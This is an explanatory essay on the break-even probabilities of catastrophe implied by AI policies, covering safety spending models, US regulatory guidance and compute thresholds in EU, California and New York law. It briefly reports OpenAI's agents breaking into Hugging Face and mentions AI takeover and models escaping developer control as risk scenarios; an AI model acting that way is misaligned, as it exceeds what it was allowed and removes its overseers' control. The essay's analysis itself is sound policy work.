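# The probabilities that AI policy proposals take for granted

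## How a policy implies a probability

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to handle the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some people want to spend public money on safety research. Others want to make developers test their most capable models before release, or to stop the development of such models altogether, and many want governments to leave the industry alone. These people differ in their values and politics, and also in how likely they think AI is to do great harm. Each proposal makes sense only if that likelihood is high enough, or low enough.

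An analyst can therefore work backward from a proposal to its break-even probability, the probability of a harm at which the policy's expected benefit equals its cost. The calculation takes one line of algebra, and doctors and regulators used versions of it long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The formula

Suppose a rule requires outside experts to test every frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its day) before its developer may release it. The testing and delays cost $2 billion a year, and the rule aims to prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real rule. How likely must the catastrophe be for the rule to be worth its cost?

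The answer depends on four quantities:

- the cost, *C*, which society pays whether or not the catastrophe was ever going to happen;
- the loss, *L*, which is the damage if it does happen;
- the baseline probability, *p*, which is the chance of the catastrophe without the rule;
- the effectiveness, *e*, which is the fraction of the baseline probability that the rule removes.

Without the rule, the expected loss (the size of the loss times its probability) is *p* × *L* a year. With the rule, the probability falls to *p* × (1 − *e*), so the expected loss falls by *p* × *e* × *L*. That fall is the benefit. Setting it equal to the cost and solving for the probability gives the break-even value, written p\*:

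p\* = *C* / (*e* × *L*)

In the illustration, $2 billion divided by $1 trillion is 0.002, so the rule has to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points a year. That reduction equals the baseline probability multiplied by the rule's effectiveness. If the rule removes a fifth of the danger, the baseline probability has to be five times the reduction, or 1% a year.

Changing one input at a time, by a factor of ten where possible, moves the result as follows.

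| Change to the illustration | Break-even baseline probability, per year |
|---|---|
| None ($2 billion cost, $1 trillion loss, 20% effectiveness) | 1% |
| Cost of $20 billion | 10% |
| Cost of $200 million | 0.1% |
| Loss of $10 trillion | 0.1% |
| Loss of $100 billion | 10% |
| Effectiveness of 2% | 10% |
| Effectiveness of 100%, the most possible | 0.2% |

Errors in the estimates of cost and effectiveness multiply. If the rule costs ten times as much as its supporters think and works a tenth as well, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 100%. If the errors are any larger, the rule would lose money even if catastrophe were certain without it. Effectiveness is probably the most worrying input for AI policy, because there is little experience from which to estimate it. It is also the input people most easily forget. Anyone who compares a policy's cost directly with the size of the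 danger is in effect assuming that the policy works perfectly.

The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion. A society that dislikes large gambles would pay more than $10 billion to avoid that risk, so its break-even probability would be lower.

Mixing up time units can also cause mistakes. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2006) used tsunamis to show that annual costs of protection should be compared with annual expected losses, not total ones. On that comparison, moving people away from most coasts would probably cost more than it saved. AI forecasts usually give a total probability over a period ("by 2040", "this century"), while budgets and compliance costs are annual. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 9.6% over ten years, so a forecaster who gives a 10%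 chance of catastrophe within a decade is almost at the illustrative rule's break-even point of 1% a year. Comparing the 10% directly with that annual figure would make the risk look ten times as high as the break-even level.

### What support and opposition imply

Suppose somebody accepts the figures for cost, loss and effectiveness, and supports the testing rule because of its expected benefit. They must think the chance of catastrophe is at least 1% a year. This is only a lower bound, because a person who believes 2% and a person who believes 40% would both support the rule. Likewise, an opponent who accepts the same figures must think the chance is below 1%, but this is only an upper bound, because they might believe 0.9% or find the whole idea absurd.

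How informative a bound is depends on how burdensome the policy is. We learn almost nothing from someone's support for a measure that imposes very little burden, because the break-even probability is so low that nearly everyone's estimate exceeds it. Opposition to the same measure is much more informative. When the burden is large, support is the more informative position because it implies a high probability, whereas many people who take the danger seriously will still be opposed.

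Several answers from one person can narrow the range. If a supporter would keep the testing rule if it cost $2 billion a year but drop it at $20 billion, and nothing else changes, their probability lies between 1% and 10% a year. These inferences hold only for the stated inputs. An opponent who thinks the rule is useless may still think catastrophe quite likely, so their opposition gives no information about the baseline probability.

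### Putting deaths into the loss

Most of the loss in a catastrophe would be deaths, but *L* must be in the same units as *C*. Governments convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, the figure they use to put a monetary value on small changes in the risk of death. In the United States it is about $10 million.

The November 2023 version of *Circular A-4*, the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, explains the term "value of a statistical life", which misleads people. The figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, not the price of any particular person's life. A statistical life is a sum of such reductions, so if two million people each face a risk of death lower by one in a million, that counts as two statistical lives. Using $10 million per life amounts to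 assuming that each of the two million would pay $10 for the reduction.

At this figure, the $1 trillion loss in the illustration corresponds to 100,000 deaths. The deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would come to $3.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year. If the $2 billion rule were still 20% effective, its break-even probability would fall from 1% a year to about 1 in 340,000 a year. This result depends on whether converting deaths to dollars still makes sense at that scale.

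OMB says the value of a statistical life has no application "to very large reductions in individual risks". A rule that lowers everybody's chance of dying by one in a million stays within that limit, even if the event it guards against would kill everybody. A policy that cut the chance of human extinction from 20% to 10% would fall well outside it, because people's willingness to pay for a tenfold smaller chance of a car crash is weak evidence of what they would give up for such a large reduction in extinction risk. In *The Big One*, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2007) put the boundary at around one in a thousand, citing work by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. The value per unit of risk stays roughly constant only below that level. The conversion is therefore defensible for the small yearly reductions that most AI rules could plausibly achieve, but it is closer to a convention for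 the largest claims about AI risk.

### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient before knowing if the patient has a disease, and the treatment helps those who have it but harms those who do not. Pauker and Kassirer (1975), in *Therapeutic Decision Making*, gave a method for calculating a treatment threshold. Under this method, the doctor should treat the patient if the probability of disease is above the threshold and withhold treatment if it is below.

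Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, *B* the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, and *H* the net harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is better on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means when *p* is above *H* / (*H* + *B*). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%, even though most patients treated near that threshold will not have the disease.

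The medical threshold is equivalent to the formula for a policy. If no catastrophe was coming, a rule costs *C*, so *H* is *C*. If one was coming, the rule saves *e* × *L* on average and still costs *C*, so *B* is *e* × *L* − *C*. Substituting these values into the medical threshold cancels the two *C*s in the denominator and leaves *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Five years later, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added the option of a diagnostic test that carries some risk and sometimes gives the wrong answer. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat at once. Between them, the doctor should test and let the result decide. The thresholds depend on whether a result could change the decision. Suppose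 an exercise test leaves the probability of heart disease at 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at anything above 50% has no use for the test, however accurate it is, because either result would lead to treatment. The same reasoning applies to proposals to study AI risks before acting on them. For the decision, research is worth the delay only if some possible finding would move the probability across the threshold for acting.

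### Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis

Pauker and Kassirer wanted to tell a doctor what to do given a probability. Posner, in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), ran the calculation in the opposite direction and asked what probability a government must have in mind, given what it does. He called this "inverse cost-benefit analysis". As Parson describes it in his review of the book, Posner divided the yearly spending against a danger by the loss the danger would cause, and read the result as the yearly probability which that spending implied. Where it came out far below the best scientific estimate, he concluded that the government should spend more. (Parson notes the family resemblance to the Hand formula, a test for negligence in American law.)

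Posner applied the method to asteroids in the book and to a bioterrorist attack in a Washington talk, which Reason magazine covered in *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*

| Danger | Spending per year | Loss | Implied probability per year | Estimated probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 10 km across, killing everyone | $4 million | $600 trillion | about 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 to 100 million |
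| Asteroid 2 km across, killing 1.5 billion | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | about 1 in 800 million | about 1 in 250,000 |
| Engineered plague killing 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | "much higher", with no figure |

The spending looked about right for the largest asteroids but thousands of times too low for the smaller ones, and Posner backed two proposals for new telescopes to find and track them. Parson found this persuasive. It is the method at its best, because astronomers can estimate the probability of an impact by counting asteroids and craters, then compare that estimate with the one the spending implies. The gap between the two is far too wide to be explained by minor disagreements about inputs.

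Oddly, though, the table puts the loss from the asteroid that kills everyone at a fifth of the loss from the one that kills a quarter of humanity. This is because Posner cut the value of a life by a factor of up to a hundred for risks of death smaller than one in a million. He used $50,000 per person for the larger asteroid (with the deaths doubled, to allow for people who would never be born) and $2 million for the smaller. Parson thought none of Posner's reasons for the cut "remotely persuasive". Dropping it only strengthens the case for spending more on asteroids, so it did little harm here, but it shows how much the estimated loss can change with the assumptions.

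The plague figures are weaker, because the last column is empty. Posner's loss was 100 million lives at $7 million each plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering, and he simply asserted that the true probability exceeded 1 in 500,000. Ronald Bailey, in the Reason article, shared that intuition but objected that the $2 billion spending figure covered only research aimed directly at biological attack. Intelligence work, military operations against terrorists and ordinary medical research also protect people, and with all of it counted Bailey guessed that the implied probability was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. On Posner's loss, that would mean between $100 billion and $1 trillion of relevant spending every year, which seems generous, since most of that money would be spent anyway for other reasons. Still, his objection is a good one, because an implied probability can change a hundredfold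 depending on which spending is counted.

Posner's estimate for climate change shows how errors and omissions can alter an implied probability. He divided $1.7 billion of spending by a $67 trillion loss from abrupt warming and reported an implied probability of 1 in 388,000 a year, which he took as proof of neglect. Parson pointed out that the division gives about 1 in 39,000. Parson also added the spending on technology that Posner had left out and moved the catastrophe a few decades into the future. These changes raised the figure to about 1 in 10,000, in the middle of the range Parson thought the evidence supported, so spending at the time might have been about right.

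Parson's deeper objection was that Posner's ratio leaves out effectiveness. If no available measure can make a catastrophe less likely, the right amount to spend is nothing, however large the expected loss. If a small sum would remove the danger entirely, the right amount may be far below the expected loss. Parson supposed that spending *E* lowers the probability according to *P* = *k* / *E*^*a*, where *k* is a constant and *a* measures how strongly the probability responds to spending. The total of spending and expected loss is then smallest when Posner's ratio, *E* / *L*, equals *a* × *P*. The ratio therefore equals the true probability only when *a* is exactly 1, meaning that each 1% of extra spending cuts the probability by 1%. Posner used the ratio only to compare numbers that were orders of magnitude apart, and it is adequate for that. It is not adequate for judging a particular policy,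 which requires comparing the added cost with the added reduction in risk.

One of Posner's cases resembles the AI debate more than the others, because the precaution would have meant giving up a technology. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. Posner put the collider's net value at $400 million over ten years and the loss if the Earth were destroyed at $600 trillion. With his 3% discount rate, those figures imply that closing the collider breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 13 million a year, though he did not calculate this threshold himself. He estimated the danger at 1 in 10 million, so he found the collider slightly not worth running. But the upper bounds that physicists had offered ran from 1 in 50,000 a year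 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on their assumptions. The threshold is precise, but these bounds span seven orders of magnitude and fall on both sides of it. Parson doubted that such a calculation would ever decide the matter, and expected the choice to depend on whether people preferred restraint or the bold pursuit of knowledge.

Assessing dangers one at a time, as Posner did, also poses a problem. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test by itself.

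### Break-even analysis in American regulation

US federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of their major rules, but often cannot quantify the main benefit. Since 2003, *Circular A-4* has offered break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis, for such cases. The agency calculates how small the unmeasured benefit could be before the rule's costs exceeded its total benefits. Officials and the public can then judge whether the real benefit is likely to be larger.

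OMB gave a worked example in the 2023 version. A pollution rule costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths worth $190 million, so its other benefits must be worth $10 million for it to break even. The pollution also makes 100,000 people ill for two days a year each, but nobody knows how many of those 200,000 sick days the rule would prevent, or what a day is worth. If the rule prevents all of them, it breaks even at $50 a day. If it prevents half, it breaks even at $100, and if it prevents a tenth, at $500. With two unknowns, the answer is a curve instead of a single number. Likewise, when an AI rule's effectiveness and baseline probability are both in doubt, any single break-even probability depends on the effectiveness that somebody chose.

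When evaluating counter-terrorism rules, analysts at the Department of Homeland Security can estimate what a security measure costs and how much damage an attack would do, but they have little basis for estimating how many attacks to expect or how many the measure would stop. So they calculate how often it would have to prevent an attack of a given size for its benefits to cover its cost. For example, a hypothetical measure that costs $100 million a year would have to prevent one attack that does $5 billion of damage every fifty years. This calculation gives the required reduction in risk, but not how much of that reduction comes from a high baseline probability of attack and how much from an effective measure. The split doesn't affect the decision on the rule, and matters only to someone who wants to infer what the rule's supporters believe about the danger.

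The 2023 revision explicitly extended the advice to catastrophes. Where an agency could estimate the damage from a catastrophic event but not how much a rule would change its probability, OMB suggested calculating how far the rule would have to lower that probability to yield a net benefit. It also warned agencies against implying that they knew whether a rule would yield a net benefit when they did not. While the revision was in draft, the research institute LawAI had asked OMB to go further and make clear that agencies should count catastrophic and existential threats even when they are very unlikely.

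The revision was to apply to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, confirms that the 2003 version is in use again.

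The 2003 guidance still includes break-even analysis, but returning to it changes the numbers an agency would put into the formula. It tells agencies to concentrate on costs and benefits to people in the United States and to report effects abroad separately, while the revision was more willing to count effects worldwide. For a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere, this difference alone can change the estimated loss more than tenfold. The two documents also differ on discounting, the practice of giving less weight to money the further off it is. Cordes gives the 2003 default rate as 7% a year, though agencies also report results at 3%, and the draft revision proposed 1.7%. A $1 trillion loss thirty years from now counts as about $130 billion today at 7% and about $600 billion at 1.7%. To break even, an AI rule paid for now and meant to reduce the risk of that loss would need a baseline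 probability more than four times as high at 7% as at 1.7%.

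## Spending public money to reduce AI risk

A government can try to lower the risk from AI by paying for work that might help, such as research on how to control advanced systems. This is the easiest AI policy to apply the break-even formula to, because the government knows the cost in advance and nobody has to give up a technology. The catastrophe in these calculations is usually human extinction.

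### The price of a 1% risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) started from the usual value of a statistical life, $10 million. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, removing that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to the average American. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the risk falls somewhere in the next two decades, people can spread the payment over twenty years at $5,000 each per year, or a little over 5% of GDP.

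Jones compared this with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while limiting a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't argue that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the price of removing the risk completely. A program that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 a person, and Jones qualifies the 5% figure with "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". A 1% risk is also ten times Parson's limit for pricing risk this way, so the $100,000 is more useful as a rough guide to the stakes than as an exact price.

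### Jones's full model

To find the best amount to spend, Jones needed an assumption about what money achieves. In the model, spending a share *x* of GDP lowers the risk to

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the baseline probability, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. Jones's main case has a one-time risk of 1% at the end of ten years, half of it removable. To set α, Jones assumed that spending the country's whole GDP for one year would eliminate half of the removable risk. That spending would lower the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones explained in slides from August 2025. Jones chose these round numbers for illustration and did not base them on data.

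In the main case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one input at a time moves it between 5.9%, when money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5%, when people also value one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including a baseline risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount for the United States is 1% of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

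However, the model seems to contain a mistake. Jones values removing all of the removable half of the risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP, more than twice that value, yet it removes only two-thirds of that half. A cruder calculation also suggests that the spending is too high. Spending a year's GDP costs each person $85,000, but the quarter-point reduction in risk it buys is worth $25,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

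The cause appears to be a mix-up of time units. Jones lets ten years of spending reduce the risk, but subtracts only one year of it from people's consumption. In the main case as Jones solved it, the first dollar breaks even at a baseline risk of about 0.24%. Subtracting all ten years raises the break-even risk to about 2.4%, so at Jones's 1% risk the best amount to spend is zero. In a rough recalculation, the best amount is also zero in most of the simulations.

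This means that the model's large answers don't follow from its assumption about effectiveness, not that AI safety spending is a waste. The assumption is very pessimistic for small budgets, since it implies that the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 9 million. The first few billion dollars spent on a neglected problem could easily do much better than that.

### Growiec and Prettner's larger figures

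Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how much extinction risk a well-meaning planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.) They split this probability into four steps:

- *p*₁, the chance that "transformative" AI arrives, able to do all economically valuable work better than people;
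- *p*₂, the chance that it then takes over the important decisions;
- *p*₃, the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start;
- *p*₄, the chance that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong.

The total is *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄. Someone who puts every step at 50% gets about 19%.

If people stay in charge, the economy grows at 1.75% a year. A takeover by a well-aligned system could raise growth to 30%. The planner has to weigh this faster growth against the chance of immediate extinction. The highest acceptable chance depends greatly on risk aversion, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. These are the results with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

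| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (Growiec and Prettner's preferred value) | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

At θ = 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept rising as people got richer, the planner would never develop the technology.

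The drop from 45% to 0.28% occurs because well-being has a ceiling when θ is above 1, but it also depends on where Growiec and Prettner put the bottom of the scale. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing, which appears to be annual income in dollars compared with one dollar a year. On that scale, people are already within 0.5% of the ceiling, so no amount of growth could justify a risk much above 0.5%. If today's consumption were only 100 times the bottom level, the same equations would give a threshold of about 6%. Someone who rejects the technology at a 1% risk may therefore be relying on this scale as much as on any belief about AI.

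Growiec and Prettner also found that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small risks. The small risks are a 1% chance of immediate extinction plus a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, and the calculation uses θ = 1. For the immediate part alone, the share of consumption *w* that the planner would give up satisfies

−ln(1 − *w*) = *p* × (ln *C*₀ + *g*/ρ)

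where *p* is the risk, *C*₀ is today's consumption relative to the bottom level, *g* is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. With their numbers the bracket is 10.8 + 10, or 20.8, so a 1% risk is worth about 19% of consumption. The delayed risk raises this to 25%. Across all the growth and discount rates they tried, the lowest figure is 12%.

Half of the bracket comes from how far above the bottom of the scale people already live, and half from the prospect of 30% growth forever. The payment also buys complete and permanent safety, which no research budget can buy. So under these assumptions perfect protection could be worth at most 25% of consumption, and that figure is of little use in setting a budget for protection that might fail.

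Growiec and Prettner present the 10% finding as holding even at the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who puts the risk of doom below 0.01%. But their two 1% risks apply only once a takeover has happened. In their illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover has a 0.5% chance. Including that chance makes the risk 1 in 10,000 and cuts the payment to about 0.14% of consumption, which is still a large sum, at some $27 billion a year for the United States.

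### A case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley and the researcher Carl Shulman think the interests of living Americans are enough to justify spending on preventing catastrophes. They wanted an argument that a democratic government could use. Longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born, often defend such spending by pointing to the future lives that extinction would prevent. Thornley and Shulman object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk.

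They define a catastrophe as a nuclear war, pandemic or AI disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that these lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion, each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting that at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. Under the assumptions they consider more reasonable, benefits exceed costs by more than 20 to 1.

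The $400 billion breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so the margin is comfortable if Shulman and Thornley's assumption about effectiveness is anywhere near right. To defend that assumption, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that match the available evidence about ours, and to consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates their guess in a form that makes it sound modest, and they offer no separate evidence for it.

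Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get $10 billion at most, so the whole package could pass the test while the AI part failed. With the same cautious inputs, the AI part alone would need to lower the risk by about 1 in 65,000 to break even. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century, which is about 1% a decade. On that estimate, the $10 billion would need to remove only about a seven-hundredth of the risk.

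### What $1 billion has to achieve

One can also work backward from an amount of spending to the reduction in risk needed to break even. For example, if all 340 million Americans died, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion. Counting only that loss, spending $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. The baseline probability this implies depends on what share of the risk the spending removes.

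| Share of the danger removed by $1 billion | Break-even baseline probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 29% |
| Less than 1 in 3.4 million | None, since the money is wasted even if extinction is certain |

As with any cheap measure, we learn more about people's views when they oppose this spending than when they support it. Opponents must either think the risk is very low or have strong doubts about the spending.

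Actual budgets are about this size. The largest funder, the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Adding up the funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are partly guesses, include some double counting, and leave out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. For comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, about 500 times the philanthropic total for that year.

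Spending $1.8 billion would break even if it reduced the risk by about 1 in 1.9 million. Jones's minimum of $310 billion a year is about 170 times as much, so each year of spending would have to reduce the risk by about 1 in 11,000 to break even.

### Saving lives elsewhere

A program can beat the $10 million standard and still be a poor use of money. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes Jones's paper. One reader replied that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To save as many on average among the world's 8 billion, $1 billion spent on AI would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000, which is 85 times the reduction in the reverse calculation.

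Shulman and Thornley's package doesn't meet this standard. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives on average, at a cost of $80,000 each. At their preferred estimate of 0.5 percentage points, the cost per life falls to $16,000, which is still about three times GiveWell's figure.

The objection is stronger against a donor than against a government. Many of the alternatives to AI research open to a US agency setting a safety budget cost millions of dollars per life saved, and health care in poor countries is not one of them. Cheap health programs also could not absorb hundreds of billions of dollars and still save a life for every $5,000. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and forecasts about $1 billion for 2026. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave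 GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), GiveWell has already lowered its bar for funding from eight times its benchmark to six times.

For a philanthropist with $1 billion, though, the comparison is fair. Giving the money to AI safety makes sense if the donor thinks it would lower the risk by more than 1 in 40,000, or cares about future generations as well as living people. Coefficient Giving is spending about $1 billion on each cause this year.

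### Whether the money works

The other objection is that nobody knows how much each dollar spent on safety would reduce the risk. Another reader, commenting on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, asked what Jones had assumed about this and observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse each other of making it worse. The reader feared that spending $100 billion a year would do more harm than good.

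This seems the better objection, because a higher estimate of the danger does not answer it. If safety research mostly helps companies build more powerful systems sooner, the spending looks worse the more dangerous those systems are. Suppose $1 billion either lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or raises it by the same amount. Counting only American lives, the spending breaks even if the chance that it helps is about 51.5%. If the effect is 1 in a million either way, the chance has to be about 65%. A funder therefore needs some reason to think the spending is more likely to help than to harm, but doesn't need to be sure.

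There is some evidence that money buys useful work. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a $36 million grant supports Redwood Research, one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Such an investigation can find faults that the developer missed, but nobody can say how much it lowers the chance of extinction.

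An additional billion dollars may also achieve less than the previous billion. Coefficient Giving staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they had closed an open call for proposals because they had too few people to run it while also seeking founders for projects nobody had proposed. According to Stan, Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but even a tenth would be more than twice the field's expected funding for 2026.

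## Compute thresholds for regulating AI models

A government that regulates AI models has to decide which ones its rules cover. Nobody knows which models are dangerous until developers have built and tested them, so lawmakers in Europe and the United States use the amount of computation that went into training a model as a proxy for danger. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

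### The thresholds in law

The European Commission treats a model that can generate language, images or video as "general-purpose" if its training took more than about 10^23 FLOP. The developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. At 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". The developer must then, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behavior, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

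A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but good safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of models above that threshold to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also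 involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophe, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

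| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Extra test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

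The main European change in 2026 was that the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU also amended the AI Act that summer, but none of the amendments listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) changed the 10^25 threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on regulating AI models after training, still gives that figure.

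### Counting the computation

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

*compute* ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The factor of 6 counts the operations per parameter for each token: about two to pass the token forward through the model, and about four to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold.

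In the other method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10^26 in nearly eight months.

The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Its guidelines of July 2025, which PPC Land (2025) republished, also set out what to count. If a developer generates private training data with another model, the computation for all of that data counts, including data the developer throws away. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count, and neither does training the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

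The distillation rule can make a large difference. Suppose a trillion-parameter parent model, trained with 10^26 FLOP, generates a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on that data and 9 trillion other tokens takes another 3 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, though its parent was trained with ten times the threshold. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other changes to a model, but its law doesn't mention distillation.

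Regulators also have to take the developers' word for these totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

### Where to draw the line

A lawmaker choosing a threshold has to judge how fast the chance that a model is dangerous rises with compute, and how bad it would be to regulate a harmless model or fail to regulate a dangerous one.

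The break-even formula gives the answer when applied to one model at a time. Let *c* be the cost of covering the model, with *L* and *e* standing for the loss and the effectiveness as before. If the probability of harm rises with compute, the line belongs at the amount of compute where that probability reaches the break-even value:

p(danger | compute) = *c* / (*e* × *L*)

The left side means the probability of danger given the compute used, if no rule covers the model.

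Suppose the duties cost $1 million per model, the harm would be $500 million, and the duties are 10% effective. The compute threshold should then be set where a model has a 2% chance of causing the harm. At $10 million per life, $500 million is the value of 50 lives, which is about the number of deaths at which California's definition of catastrophe begins.

Lowering the threshold brings in more models, but the formula does not include the number of models near the threshold because it considers whether regulating each one is worth the cost. The number matters only if it changes the cost per model, for example because a small regulator can't keep up.

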